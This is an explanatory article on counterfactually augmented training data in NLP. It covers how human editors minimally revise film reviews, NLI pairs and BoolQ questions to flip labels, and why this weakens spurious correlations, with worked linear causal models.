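# Counterfactually revised examples as training data for robust models

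## Why ordinary labels leave a model free to use the wrong features

Counterfactually augmented data (CAD) is machine learning training data that combines ordinary labelled examples with minimally edited versions that have a different correct label. For example, a person takes a negative film review and changes as little as possible until "positive" becomes the right label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) built the first datasets under this name in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hoping to train classifiers that depend less on words that merely happen to accompany a label.

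Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) give a typical pair of film reviews in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. In the original, "the premise is promising, gags are copious and offbeat humour abounds", but the film "fails miserably" to connect with its audience. An expert editor made the review positive by changing the premise to "perfect", the gags to "hilarious", and the failure to connect to "creates a deep connection with the audience", but kept the statement that offbeat humour abounds.

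Two unrelated reviews, one negative and one positive, would differ in hundreds of words, as well as in film, genre, length and the writer's habits. Any of these differences could explain the two labels, and the labels don't show which one does. In this edited pair, nearly all of that stays fixed while the label changes, so whatever determines the label must involve the few edited words. Even if the training algorithm has no record of which examples are paired, "offbeat humour" still appears once under each label.

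### What a classifier can learn from labels alone

Supervised text classification starts from a list of pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y its label. A training algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions match the labels as often as possible. A feature is any property of the text that the model can use to predict the label, such as a word, a phrase or the number of sentences. Causal features make the label correct, while spurious features predict it in the training data without making it correct. Training does not distinguish between the two, because it rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label. *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007) describes this as a credit assignment problem, in which many features of a text could be responsible for its label and the algorithm needs a lot of data to find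 out which ones were.

Sentiment classifiers for film reviews can learn the wrong features. The usual dataset holds 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), each labeled positive or negative. Kaushik and colleagues trained linear classifiers, which give every word a weight, on a sample of these reviews and looked at the words with the largest weights. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review, even though calling something a horror film is not a criticism. "Script" and "minutes" were also among the negative signs, and "romantic," "my" and "lives" were among the positive ones.

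Kaushik and colleagues explain such associations as confounding, which means that two things occur together because of something else, often a common cause, and not because one produces the other. Suppose, purely for illustration, that studios make horror films on small budgets and that small budgets make for bad films. Then the budget would drive up both the word "horror" and the number of bad reviews, with no influence running from the word to the verdict. The practical test is an intervention: change the genre, leave the opinion alone, and ask whether the label still applies. (The causal model behind this needs a section of its own.)

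To measure roughly how much of this stray signal there is, the same researchers deleted the edited spans from the original reviews, trained models on the remaining text, which was compatible with either verdict, and tested them on intact reviews. Two simple word-based classifiers and a small recurrent network reached 58 to 60% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Two models pre-trained on other text did no better than guessing. The leftover signal is therefore real but modest, at least with 1,700 training reviews.

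### Artifacts in natural language inference

A more striking example is natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. A premise about an older man with glasses entails "The man wears glasses", contradicts "The man has no glasses", and is neutral towards "The man wears bifocals". The Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI) holds about 550,000 such pairs. To create them, crowd workers were given a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of the three labels.

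In natural language inference, the label describes a relation between two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, yet a model can often predict it from the hypothesis alone. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural classifier on only the hypotheses and got 69.0% of the SNLI test set right, against 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% with a simpler classifier that uses only which words and word pairs occur. Potts, in the Stanford course slides *Natural Language Inference*, gives 65 to 70% as typical.

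The reason lies in how people write hypotheses when they have many to write. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker produced the contradiction by inserting "not" and the neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, that she sells them to provide for her family. The entailed hypothesis drops the detail and mentions "at least three people". Researchers call a spurious feature that arises in this way, from how people wrote or collected a dataset, an artifact. Gururangan and colleagues looked for artifacts with pointwise mutual information,

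PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / ( p(word) · p(class) ) ],

which is positive when a word turns up with a class more often than it would if the two were independent. "Nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" point to contradiction, the last of these probably because so many of the captions describe dogs. Length gives the label away too: half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) are neutral. Some of the habits may even go back to the worked example in SNLI's own instructions, whose entailed sentence has "animals outdoors" where the premise has two dogs in a field.

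Even if a model can score well using only artifacts, models that see both sentences may not rely on them. To test whether they do, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples that it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. Part of that gap may be because the second group is harder, since a contradiction without a "not" in it can be subtler, but a difference of twenty points is hard to explain by difficulty alone.

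More data of the same kind doesn't fix the problem. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier reached 60.2% accuracy when trained on 8,300 SNLI examples and 69.0% when trained on 500,000. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) also reports artifacts in NLI data written by language models rather than crowd workers, and in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) the top cues for contradiction are still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

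An ordinary test set hides this problem because it normally comes from the same source as the training set and has the same artifacts. Gardner and colleagues point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in SNLI's entailment examples, in either the training or the test set. A model that treats "cat" as evidence against entailment therefore loses almost no accuracy on the test set. Researchers instead measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source or domain. For instance, they may test a classifier trained on film reviews on product reviews or tweets, where the word "horror" may not predict sentiment. OOD accuracy is an imperfect measure, since new vocabulary can also lower it, but it is the usual way to test whether a model has learned features that also work on other data.

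Along with IMDb sentiment and SNLI inference, this literature often uses BoolQ, a collection of yes/no questions, each with a passage that settles the answer. One BoolQ passage states that Guinness no longer lists Yonge Street as the longest street in the world. Given that passage, the answer to the made-up question "Does Guinness list Yonge Street as the longest street today?" is no, but changing the question to "Did Guinness ever list it as the longest?" makes the answer yes. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, had crowd workers edit BoolQ questions in roughly this way.

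Two models, BERT and RoBERTa, also recur. BERT is a transformer, a type of neural network, pre-trained on a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of a single task. RoBERTa has essentially the same design but more pre-training. The models date from 2018 and 2019 and are far smaller than current language models, so results with them are mainly evidence about models of that generation.

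### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

Gururangan and colleagues considered repairing a dataset by deleting the examples that a hypothesis-only model gets right, but they saw two problems. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make the word a sign of entailment or neutrality, which is a new artifact. The deletions would also remove valid inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". The researchers suggested balancing artifacts across the labels instead, and there are two ways to do that by editing text.

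In counterfactually augmented data (CAD), an editor changes a causal feature so that the label flips, and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each example (x, y) in the original dataset D is paired with a revised version (x′, y′), where y′ ≠ y. A negative review of a horror film, for instance, gets a positive counterpart about the same film.

Another approach is to change the spurious feature and keep the label. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) did this automatically for gendered words in coreference resolution, the task of working out which expressions refer to the same person or thing. Given "The doctor ran because he is late", their program makes a copy with "she", and the pronoun refers to the doctor in both. If D is the original dataset and c swaps the gendered words, the enlarged dataset is D ∪ {(c(x), y)}, where the label y stays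 the same. On one coreference model, this cut the measured link between gender and occupation by 66%, while accuracy on the original test set barely changed, from 67.2 to 67.4 on a standard score out of 100. Confusingly, Lu and colleagues called their method counterfactual data augmentation (CDA).

The two kinds of edit require different knowledge. To swap gendered words, one must already suspect that gender is a spurious feature and have a list of words to swap. The simplest version used 124 pairs, according to *It's All in the Name* (2019), which later refined the technique. A program can then make the swaps, with some care over grammar and names, since a sentence that calls Elizabeth a queen should not end up calling her a king. Someone who edits a review from negative to positive doesn't need to know which spurious features the dataset contains, such as "horror" predicting bad reviews.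 The editor does need to know what makes a review negative, which in 2019 required a person. Adversarial examples, which researchers construct to make a model fail, usually belong with the edits that keep the label, because the model's answer changes although the correct answer does not.

### Earlier uses of near-identical pairs

Pairs of texts that differ in a word or two and have different answers are older than CAD, though their first prominent use was in testing. In a Winograd schema, which Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to. For example, "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", but to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern required every question to have such a paired version so that word order or choice of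 vocabulary could not give the answer away.

The requirement turned out to be weaker than they had hoped. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2019 fine-tuned transformers were answering more than 90% of the questions correctly. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) describes one such system whose developers suspected that its score on WinoGrande, a much larger collection of similar questions, came from a systematic bias in that collection. If they were right, a dataset of twins can have artifacts too.

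Zaidan and colleagues brought the idea into training. They asked annotators of film reviews to highlight the passages that justified the label, which they called rationales, and then made contrast documents by deleting one highlighted passage at a time. A positive review without its most enthusiastic sentence is not a negative review, so these documents received no new label. The researchers required only that the classifier be less sure of them. For a linear classifier with weights w, a review x with label y (+1 or −1) and a contrast document v, the extra condition is

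(w·x − w·v) · y ≥ μ,

where μ sets how large the drop in confidence should be; the training procedure may violate the condition at a price. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. For three of the four annotators whom the researchers timed, highlighting roughly doubled the time per review.

### In what sense an edit is an explanation

Zaidan and colleagues proposed that annotators, who already indicate the right answer, should also indicate why it is right. An annotator could explain this in a sentence, but a plain classifier cannot use a sentence about its training data. Highlighting words takes less work than editing the text, and it worked well for a linear model, in which every word is a separate feature and deleting the word removes the feature. In a deep network, the representation of each word depends on its neighbours, and Kaushik and colleagues thought it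 much less clear how to train such a network on highlights. Deleting words also leaves broken sentences.

A revised example avoids this problem because it is just another text with a label. Any classifier that can train on (x, y) can train on (x′, y′), with no new objective and no change to the model. The revision demonstrates the reason for the original label by showing which words had to change to turn a negative review into a positive one. It also keeps the reason in context, which seems to matter. When Zaidan and colleagues trained a classifier on the highlighted phrases alone, it did worse than one trained on reviews with those phrases removed.

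The edit is still only a partial explanation, because it shows that a set of changes was enough to flip the label, but not that each change was needed or that no other changes would have worked. Two people who edit the same review often change different words. If a critic wrote that the acting was wooden and the plot absurd, an editor might reverse the verdict by changing mainly one of these criticisms.

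## How people write and check the edits

Kaushik and colleagues recruited their editors on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 tasks with an approval rate above 97%, and they revised their instructions after pilot tests. 713 people took part, and 518 of them wrote edits that were included in the final data.

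### Revising film reviews

Each editor saw a film review and the label opposite to its own, and changed the review in a text box. The instructions asked for "a small number of changes" that would satisfy three conditions:

1. The new label accurately describes the revised review.
2. The review stays coherent.
3. No part of it changes unnecessarily.

The third condition separates an edit from a new example, because an entirely new review with the new label would satisfy the first two. It is also the vaguest, since the instructions set no limit on the number of changes. *People Make Better Edits* (2023) includes a prompt for language models that illustrates the idea with a bad and a good edit. In the original message, the writer finds it weird when girls have ugly handwriting or boys have good handwriting. The bad edit changes this to a remark about "people" and drops half the sentence. The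 good edit still mentions girls and boys, but the writer now finds it "nice" when either group has beautiful handwriting.

In practice, a minimal edit is one that preserves much of the original. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) defines minimality this way and warns that a smaller edit may still exist.

Kaushik and colleagues started from the 25,000 training reviews in the IMDb dataset. They dropped the longest 20% to keep the work manageable and drew 2,500 of the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review, producing about 5,000 revisions. The researchers read them all over four weeks and rejected roughly 2% because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Sixty reviews had no acceptable revision left. For each of the other 2,440, the researchers picked one revision at random. They split these revisions into 1,707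 for training, 245 for validation (choosing a model's settings) and 488 for testing. With the originals added, the training set holds 3,414 reviews.

The grounds for rejection cover the first condition, that the sentiment flips, but not the third, that the editor changes no more than necessary. An editor could apparently rewrite far more than necessary and still have the revision accepted if the sentiment flipped.

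### Revising premises and hypotheses

NLI has two texts to edit and three labels, so the procedure is more elaborate. Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 pairs from SNLI, balanced across the labels. In one task, workers left the premise alone and revised the hypothesis twice, once towards each of the other two labels. In another, they left the hypothesis alone and revised the premise twice. The instructions avoided technical terms by requiring Sentence 2 to be "definitely True", "definitely False" or "May be True", given that Sentence 1 is true.

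An original pair (p, h) therefore gains four revised versions:

(p, h′), (p, h″), (p′, h), (p″, h).

The original hypothesis h now occurs with three different premises and has a different label each time. This design makes the data repetitive. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found about 70% as many distinct sequences of two to four words in the augmented data as in an ordinary SNLI sample of the same size.

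A separate group of workers checked the labels, with three workers per pair. The researchers accepted unanimous verdicts and checked the remaining pairs themselves. They kept an original only if all four of its revisions passed, which removed about 9% of the data. If revisions failed independently, a 9% loss among groups of four would mean that only a little over 2% of individual revisions were wrong, about the same as for the film reviews. The final training set has 1,666 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones, with another 800 revised pairs for validation and 1,600 for testing.

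### What the editors changed

Kaushik and colleagues identified eight common kinds of edit in the film reviews.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing modifiers | "highly fascinating and thoroughly captivating" | "highly expected and thoroughly mind numbing" |
| Inserting modifiers | "Atlantis' landscape" | "Atlantis' predictable landscape" |
| Recasting a fact as a hope | "is fantastic" | "is supposed to be fantastic" |
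| Suggesting sarcasm | a deep and realistic view | a "deep" and "realistic" (who are they kidding?) view |
| Weakening with a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
| Inserting phrases | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
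| Changing the rating | "3 stars out of 10" | "8 stars out of 10" |

A simple word-counting classifier can most easily use the first kind of edit, which replaces a positive word with a negative one. "Supposed to be fantastic" is harder to use because the praise stays in the text and only its context changes. The change of perspective barely alters the facts, since saying that not all of the story makes full sense suggests that some of it does.

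Editors who made negative reviews positive most often removed "bad", "even" and "worst", and most often inserted "great", "good" and "best". When editors made positive reviews negative, the two words they removed most often, "movie" and "film", were also the two they inserted most often. Neither word expresses an opinion, so the editors were probably rewriting whole phrases that contained them, and some of the edits were evidently larger than necessary.

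The NLI edits change the facts described. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, an editor changed the entailed hypothesis "Students are indoors" to a contradiction by placing the students on a soccer field. Another editor started with a premise about a woman washing dishes on a river bank and a neutral hypothesis that added that she was camping. Deleting the camping detail made the hypothesis entailed. Editors also changed numbers. If the premise describes a lady with a baby and four other children, a hypothesis with "three children" contradicts it, while one with "many children" is entailed. Other edits added or removed negation, as in the hypotheses about the man with glasses.

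Premise edits tend to add or remove evidence. For example, if a man on a river bank has "only a camera" with him, he is not fishing. If the premise mentions an elderly "person" instead of a woman, readers can no longer conclude that there is an elderly woman in the crowd.

Some examples in this catalogue are disputable. One editor changed a woman cutting something with scissors into a woman reading about scissors, to contradict the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A strict reader could answer "neutral", because the woman may also have a tool in her hand while she reads. Another editor replaced a grill with a chair so that "A man is outside" would no longer follow, which assumes that grills stand outdoors. SNLI labels depend on what people find plausible about an everyday scene, and the edits change the labels by the same standard.

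Other researchers have since used rules to sort such edits. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, sort them by grammatical form. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (2021) sorts them by whether the edit acts directly on the concept behind the label, as 79% of the edits to sexist messages did.

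### How far two editors agree

Because two people revised every film review, Kaushik and colleagues could compare where each of them had made changes. They marked every position in the original where an editor had replaced or inserted something, and then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of marks. If A and B are the positions that the two editors changed,

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

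which is the number of positions that both changed, divided by the number that at least one of them changed. Suppose that one editor changes the 3rd, 4th and 10th words of a review and the other changes the 4th, 10th, 15th and 16th. They share two positions out of five, so the similarity is 40%.

On average, both editors changed 25.5% of the places in a review that either of them changed. This overlap fell steadily with review length, from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 tokens to 16.2% for the longest reviews (301 to 329 tokens).

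A similarity of 16.2% is low, but probably well above chance. Two editors who each changed a random tenth of the words would reach a similarity of about 5%. To reach 16.2% by chance, each would have to change more than a quarter of the review, which is hard to reconcile with "a small number of changes".

The measure also misses some agreement between editors. If one editor replaces "promising" with "dull" and another inserts "hardly" before it, both have reversed the same judgement, but comparing only replacements or only insertions shows no overlap. The average similarity was 19.3% for replacements and 14.3% for insertions. Both were lower than the combined figure, most likely because two editors often changed the same spot in different ways.

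Even so, much of the disagreement must be real, because there is usually more than one way to flip a label. *Call me sexist, but* (2020) describes a similar project in which workers edited sexist messages until they were no longer sexist. For the message "women are usually not as smart as men", one suggested edit deletes "not" and another replaces "smart" with "tall". Both edits follow the instructions, but they change different words. The original sentence is sexist because of what "not" and "smart" mean together, so it makes little sense to ask which edit reveals the cause of the label. Joshi and He give an NLI example in which two children are eating, and an editor can contradict the premise by saying that the children are drinking or that there are three of them.

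An editor's choice to leave a word alone is weak evidence that the word is irrelevant, because in a long film review a second editor might well have changed it. Such disagreements don't appear in the final dataset because Kaushik and colleagues kept only one of the two revisions. The project on sexist messages preserved some of the alternatives by collecting 984 edits for 466 messages, about two each.

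On average, editors change words that also matter in other domains, even though any two editors pick different ones. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested this by replacing words in the original reviews with random ones before training a linear classifier. Replacing all the words that editors had changed lowered its accuracy on Yelp reviews of businesses by 28.7 points, while replacing the words they had left alone raised it by 1.5 points.

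The same researchers suggest that an editor may be changing the causal feature directly, or may be imagining the review that the critic would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else equal. Low agreement is less surprising on the second view, because a critic with the opposite opinion could have written many different reviews. On either view, it seems wrong to penalize an edit for being incomplete. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* therefore scores edits by precision, the share of the changes that fall on passages human annotators highlighted as evidence. Scoring edits by how much of the evidence they cover would reward longer edits.

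### Several edits for each BoolQ question

Khashabi and colleagues mainly wanted more useful training data for the same money. They sampled about 4,000 BoolQ questions and asked workers to flip the answer by changing only the question. Workers could add or remove at most four terms, a much firmer limit than the one for film reviews, and the result had to be a proper English question. The workers wrote several versions of each question.

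A RoBERTa classifier fine-tuned on BoolQ was also run on each new question, and workers kept revising until its confidence in the correct answer was low. The classifier did not have to get the question wrong, and some of the final questions were easy for it. This was meant to discourage routine edits. Pilot tests had shown that people use different tricks on "yes" questions than on "no" questions, so the researchers collected the two kinds separately to let workers concentrate on one.

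Khashabi and colleagues wanted many of the edits to BoolQ questions to change the answer, but they did not require every edit to do so. Their collection therefore mixes counterfactual revisions, in the sense of CAD, with rewordings that keep the label. For example, one original question was whether there would be a fourth season of the TV series *Da Vinci's Demons* (no). Its variants include "Was there a season 3" (yes), "Will there be no season 4" (yes) and "There be a season 4" (no). The last variant stayed in the data even though it is ungrammatical and has the same answer as the original.

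This makes verification more important, because the label comes from the people who answer the question, not from the editor's intention. In the first round, three workers answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". The researchers discarded questions without a consistent majority and those that most workers thought unanswerable. To save time, these workers saw all the versions of a question together. But a question may be clear only when read beside its other versions, so in a second round workers saw each question alone and answered yes or no. The researchers again removed questions on which the workers disagreed.

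The remaining 17,323 questions formed 4,064 groups, with a mean of 4.3 questions per group and a median of 3. The labels seem about as reliable as the original ones. When five new workers answered the edited questions, their majority answer matched the label 89.4% of the time, compared with human accuracy of 89.0% on the original BoolQ.

Gardner and colleagues object to having a model in the loop. They argue that editors who watch a model's output drift towards that model's weaknesses, when the edits should show where the correct label changes. They allow a model only for a handful of trial edits, to find out which phenomena are worth the effort. RoBERTa, trained on the original BoolQ questions, correctly answered 68.7% of the questions that crowd workers had edited with a model in the loop and 71.1% of a smaller set that experts had edited without one. The editors differed in other ways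 too, so the comparison is rough, but the model in the loop does not seem to have made the questions much harder than careful experts would have.

### Choosing, instructing and checking editors

A good record on Mechanical Turk does not guarantee good edits. For *CORE* (2022), workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks edited NLI hypotheses with the help of suggested sentences. The researchers found the quality "quite poor" and blamed the lack of a qualification test. Khashabi and colleagues built such a test into their instructions, and workers had to pass it before starting. The project on sexist messages also screened its workers after showing them guidelines and examples. Annotators then re-labelled the edited messages, and the researchers discarded only 2.3% for still being sexist.

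Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset, rather than crowd workers, edit its test examples. The editors work from a list of phenomena that the dataset should cover, because these are hard to explain to outsiders. When some of the researchers answered examples that others on the team had edited, they scored 93.9% on the edited film reviews and 94.3% on the originals. The similar scores are reassuring about expert edits, although the people tested were also co-authors. The recommendation is for test sets of about a thousand examples, and few researchers would want to write a large training set this way.

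*CONDAQA* (2022), a reading comprehension dataset about negation, had crowd workers write three edited versions of each passage: a paraphrase that kept the meaning, a version that changed what the negation applied to, and a version that reversed the negated event. They also had to adjust the rest of the passage to keep it consistent. Experts gave feedback on the work in more than 15 rounds. The fixed list of edits guarantees that the examples vary in known ways, whereas the editors of film reviews could make whatever change came to mind first.

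Even with so much supervision, people disagree about which edits are valid. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) asked researchers and doctoral students in the field to judge human edits from CONDAQA shown next to edits by a language model. The judges accepted 90.3% of the human edits that reversed the negation, but only 64.5% of the paraphrases and 61.3% of the changes in what the negation applied to. The samples were small, about 30 edits of each kind, and the side-by-side comparison probably drew attention to small flaws. Gill and colleagues still regard the human edits as valid, and think the original workers interpreted the definitions slightly differently and sometimes added some flair.

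Long texts are also harder to edit and check. In *CREST* (2023), doctoral students rated edited texts for validity and naturalness without knowing how each was produced. Film reviews scored lower than SNLI pairs on both, and the raters agreed less often about them.

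## Why an edited pair can break a spurious correlation

Suppose 100 film reviews in a training set contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. A classifier can learn to treat the word as evidence of a negative review. Editors then revise a copy of each review so that the opposite label applies, but they keep the word "horror" because a film's genre does not make a review negative. The revised copies add 70 positive and 30 negative reviews to the training set. Of the 200 reviews that now contain the word, 100 are positive and 100 are negative, so the word no longer predicts the label.

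If a share p of the original reviews containing a certain word are negative, then a share 1 − p of their revisions are, so the average of the two is one half whatever p is. This holds for every word that editors leave alone, including words that nobody suspected. In Kaushik and colleagues' linear classifiers, "horror", "romantic" and "script" lost their large weights once the training set combined originals and revisions.

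The training set needs both the original reviews and their revisions. In the revisions alone, "horror" would be a sign of a positive review, so a model trained only on them would learn the opposite mistake. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) tested each word for a statistically significant association with a label. They found no apparent difference in these associations between original IMDb reviews and expert edits, which always changed the label. They prove that the only practical way to balance an edited set by itself is to change the label about half the time, but the proof relies on strong independence assumptions that they concede human edits cannot satisfy. Expert edits of BoolQ questions came close to this rate. For the median word, the label had changed in 43% of the edited questions that contained it, and almost no word had a significant association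 with a label.

That rule doesn't apply to a training set that keeps the originals. If only half of the 100 edits had changed the label, the edited reviews would be evenly split, but 120 of the 200 reviews of horror films in the combined set would still be negative.

In NLI, the same counting applies to whole sentences, because each original hypothesis appears once with each of the three labels. Kaushik and colleagues' hypothesis-only classifier scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 ordinary examples, but only 44.0% after training on 8,300 original and revised examples combined. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.7%. The classifier may have stayed above that baseline because each revised hypothesis appears with only one label.

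A model that can tell revised texts from original ones could still rely on a spurious correlation, even when the word counts are balanced. It could treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review in originals and a sign of a positive one in revisions. A linear classifier cannot do this, since it gives each word the same weight in every text. BERT could identify which film reviews were revised with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but in NLI it did about as well as guessing.

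### Which correlations should disappear

Word counts don't show which words should be balanced. "Amazing" also appears more often in positive reviews, and Gardner and colleagues argue that even this correlation is spurious in a test of language understanding. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can appear in a negative review and would not judge by that word alone.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes "pizza" from "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". It is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually preserves the sentiment, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A word can also affect sentiment without being correlated with it. If reviewers used "was" and "wasn't" equally often before both "delicious" and "disappointing", neither the verb nor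 the adjective would predict the sentiment by itself, although changing either one would reverse it.

Someone has to judge what the label depends on, and in counterfactually augmented data (CAD) the editor does this by choosing what to change. When an editor turns a positive pizza review into a negative one, "pizza" stays in both versions and loses its correlation with the label, while "amazing" is removed from the negative version and keeps its correlation. This is probably an advantage over balancing every word, which *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns discards meaningful signal.

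The judgement is less clear for a word like "not". In SNLI it is an artifact because it predicts contradiction even without the premise, but deleting it from a hypothesis often changes the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that spurious features on which the label partly depends are more common in language tasks than purely irrelevant ones. Editors will probably change such words often, and the counting argument applies only to words they leave unchanged.

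### A linear model with a hidden common cause

Counting explains how CAD removes a correlation, but not why a model would use "horror" when the review also contains the critic's opinion. In *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2021, Kaushik and colleagues answer this with a small linear model:

z = u_z

x₁ = b·z + u₁

x₂ = c·z + u₂

y = a·x₁ + u_y

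Here x₁ is the causal feature, x₂ is the spurious feature, and y is the label, which is a number in this model. The hidden variable z influences both features. In the film example, x₁ could be the opinion the review expresses, x₂ the mention of horror, and z the film's budget. The u terms are independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero, and a, b and c are the strengths of the causal links.

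A linear classifier that sees only x₁ and x₂ predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the average squared error, gives the weights

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₂, y)] / D

β₂ = [Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂, y) − Cov(x₁, x₂)·Cov(x₁, y)] / D

where D = Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁, x₂)².

Now set a, b, c and the variance of every u term to 1. Each feature then has variance 2, because it adds two independent influences of variance 1. The two features share only z, so their covariance is 1. The covariance with the label is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. This gives

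β₁ = (2·2 − 1·1) / (2·2 − 1) = 1

β₂ = (2·1 − 1·2) / (2·2 − 1) = 0.

The spurious feature gets no weight even though it correlates with the label. Once the classifier knows x₁ exactly, x₂ has nothing to add.

The result changes if the classifier sees x₁ only with some measurement noise. With independent noise of variance 1, the variance of the observed x₁ rises from 2 to 3 and the covariances stay the same:

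β₁ = (2·2 − 1·1) / (3·2 − 1) = 0.6

β₂ = (3·1 − 1·2) / (3·2 − 1) = 0.2.

The classifier now uses x₂ because x₂ contains information about z, which helps estimate the true x₁. If the noise has variance s, the weights in this example are 3/(3 + 2s) on x₁ and s/(3 + 2s) on x₂. As s grows, the weight on the causal feature falls towards 0 and the weight on the spurious feature rises towards 0.5.

Using x₂ lowers the error in the training domain. The predictor with weights 0.6 and 0.2 has an average squared error of 1.6 there, compared with about 1.67 for the best predictor that uses only the noisy x₁. But suppose that in a new domain the link between z and x₂ has the opposite sign, as if horror films there had large budgets. The first predictor's error then rises to 1.92, while the second's stays at about 1.67.

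If someone intervenes on x₁ and sets it independently of z, neither x₁ nor y covaries with x₂ any longer. Both terms in the numerator of β₂ are then zero, so β₂ is zero however noisy the measurement of x₁ is.

| Situation | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| x₁ with noise of variance 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Both features with noise of variance 1 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| x₁ with noise of variance 1, but independent of z | 0.667 | 0 |

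The last row assumes that the true x₁ still has variance 2.

Kaushik and colleagues compare editing to such an intervention, but an editor does not choose x₁ at random. The editor replaces a value of x₁ for which the label applies with one for which it does not. In the simplest case, the editor changes x₁ to −x₁ and leaves x₂ alone. The covariance between the two features is then 1 in the originals and −1 in the revisions, so it cancels in the combined data. The covariance between x₂ and the label also cancels, which is the counting argument in another form.

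The explanation depends on measurement noise, which a written review doesn't obviously have. The researchers argue that a network trained on a finite sample represents text imperfectly, and that this has a similar effect. For instance, a classifier that only counts words gets only a noisy measure of the opinion in "supposed to be fantastic". The analogy is plausible, but the derivation does not establish it.

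### When the label comes before the text

So far, the text has caused the label, as it does when an annotator reads a review and decides that it is negative. But a critic normally has an opinion first and then writes the review. In this anticausal reading, the label y is the critic's opinion and x₁ consists of the words that result from it. The hidden cause z influences both y and some other attribute q, such as the film's genre, and q produces the spurious feature x₂:

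q = a·z + u_q

y = b·z + u_y

x₁ = d·y + u₁

x₂ = c·q + u₂

With every coefficient and variance again equal to 1 and no measurement noise, the weights are 0.625 on x₁ and 0.125 on x₂. The genre still helps to predict the opinion because the words are an imperfect record of it. Adding measurement noise of variance 1 to x₁ changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.18.

In this reading, Kaushik and colleagues treat the experimenter as intervening on the label and the editor as simulating the same critic with the opposite opinion. An ordinary dataset doesn't contain the review this critic would have written with that opinion, because each critic wrote only one version. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes this as the central missing-data problem of causal inference and argues that counterfactual examples are valuable because they address it directly. Since the new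 opinion is independent of z, the weight on x₂ is again zero.

Joshi and He reach the same result with a simpler anticausal model. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the causal and spurious features are each normally distributed around a mean whose sign depends on the label. If the means are +1 and −1 and the variances are 1, least squares gives each feature a weight of 1/3, since nothing in the original data distinguishes them. The best edit moves the causal feature to the mean of the opposite class and leaves the spurious feature alone. Training on both the original and edited versions gives the causal feature a weight of 1/2 and the spurious feature a weight of 0. This assumes the editor changes every causal feature, because any left unchanged look spurious too.

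The reading that fits depends on the dataset. In SNLI, the label came first, because workers received a label and wrote a hypothesis to match it. For the edited BoolQ questions, people read each question with its passage and then answered it, so the text came first. The edited NLI pairs fit both readings, since one group of workers wrote text to match a label and another group judged the result.

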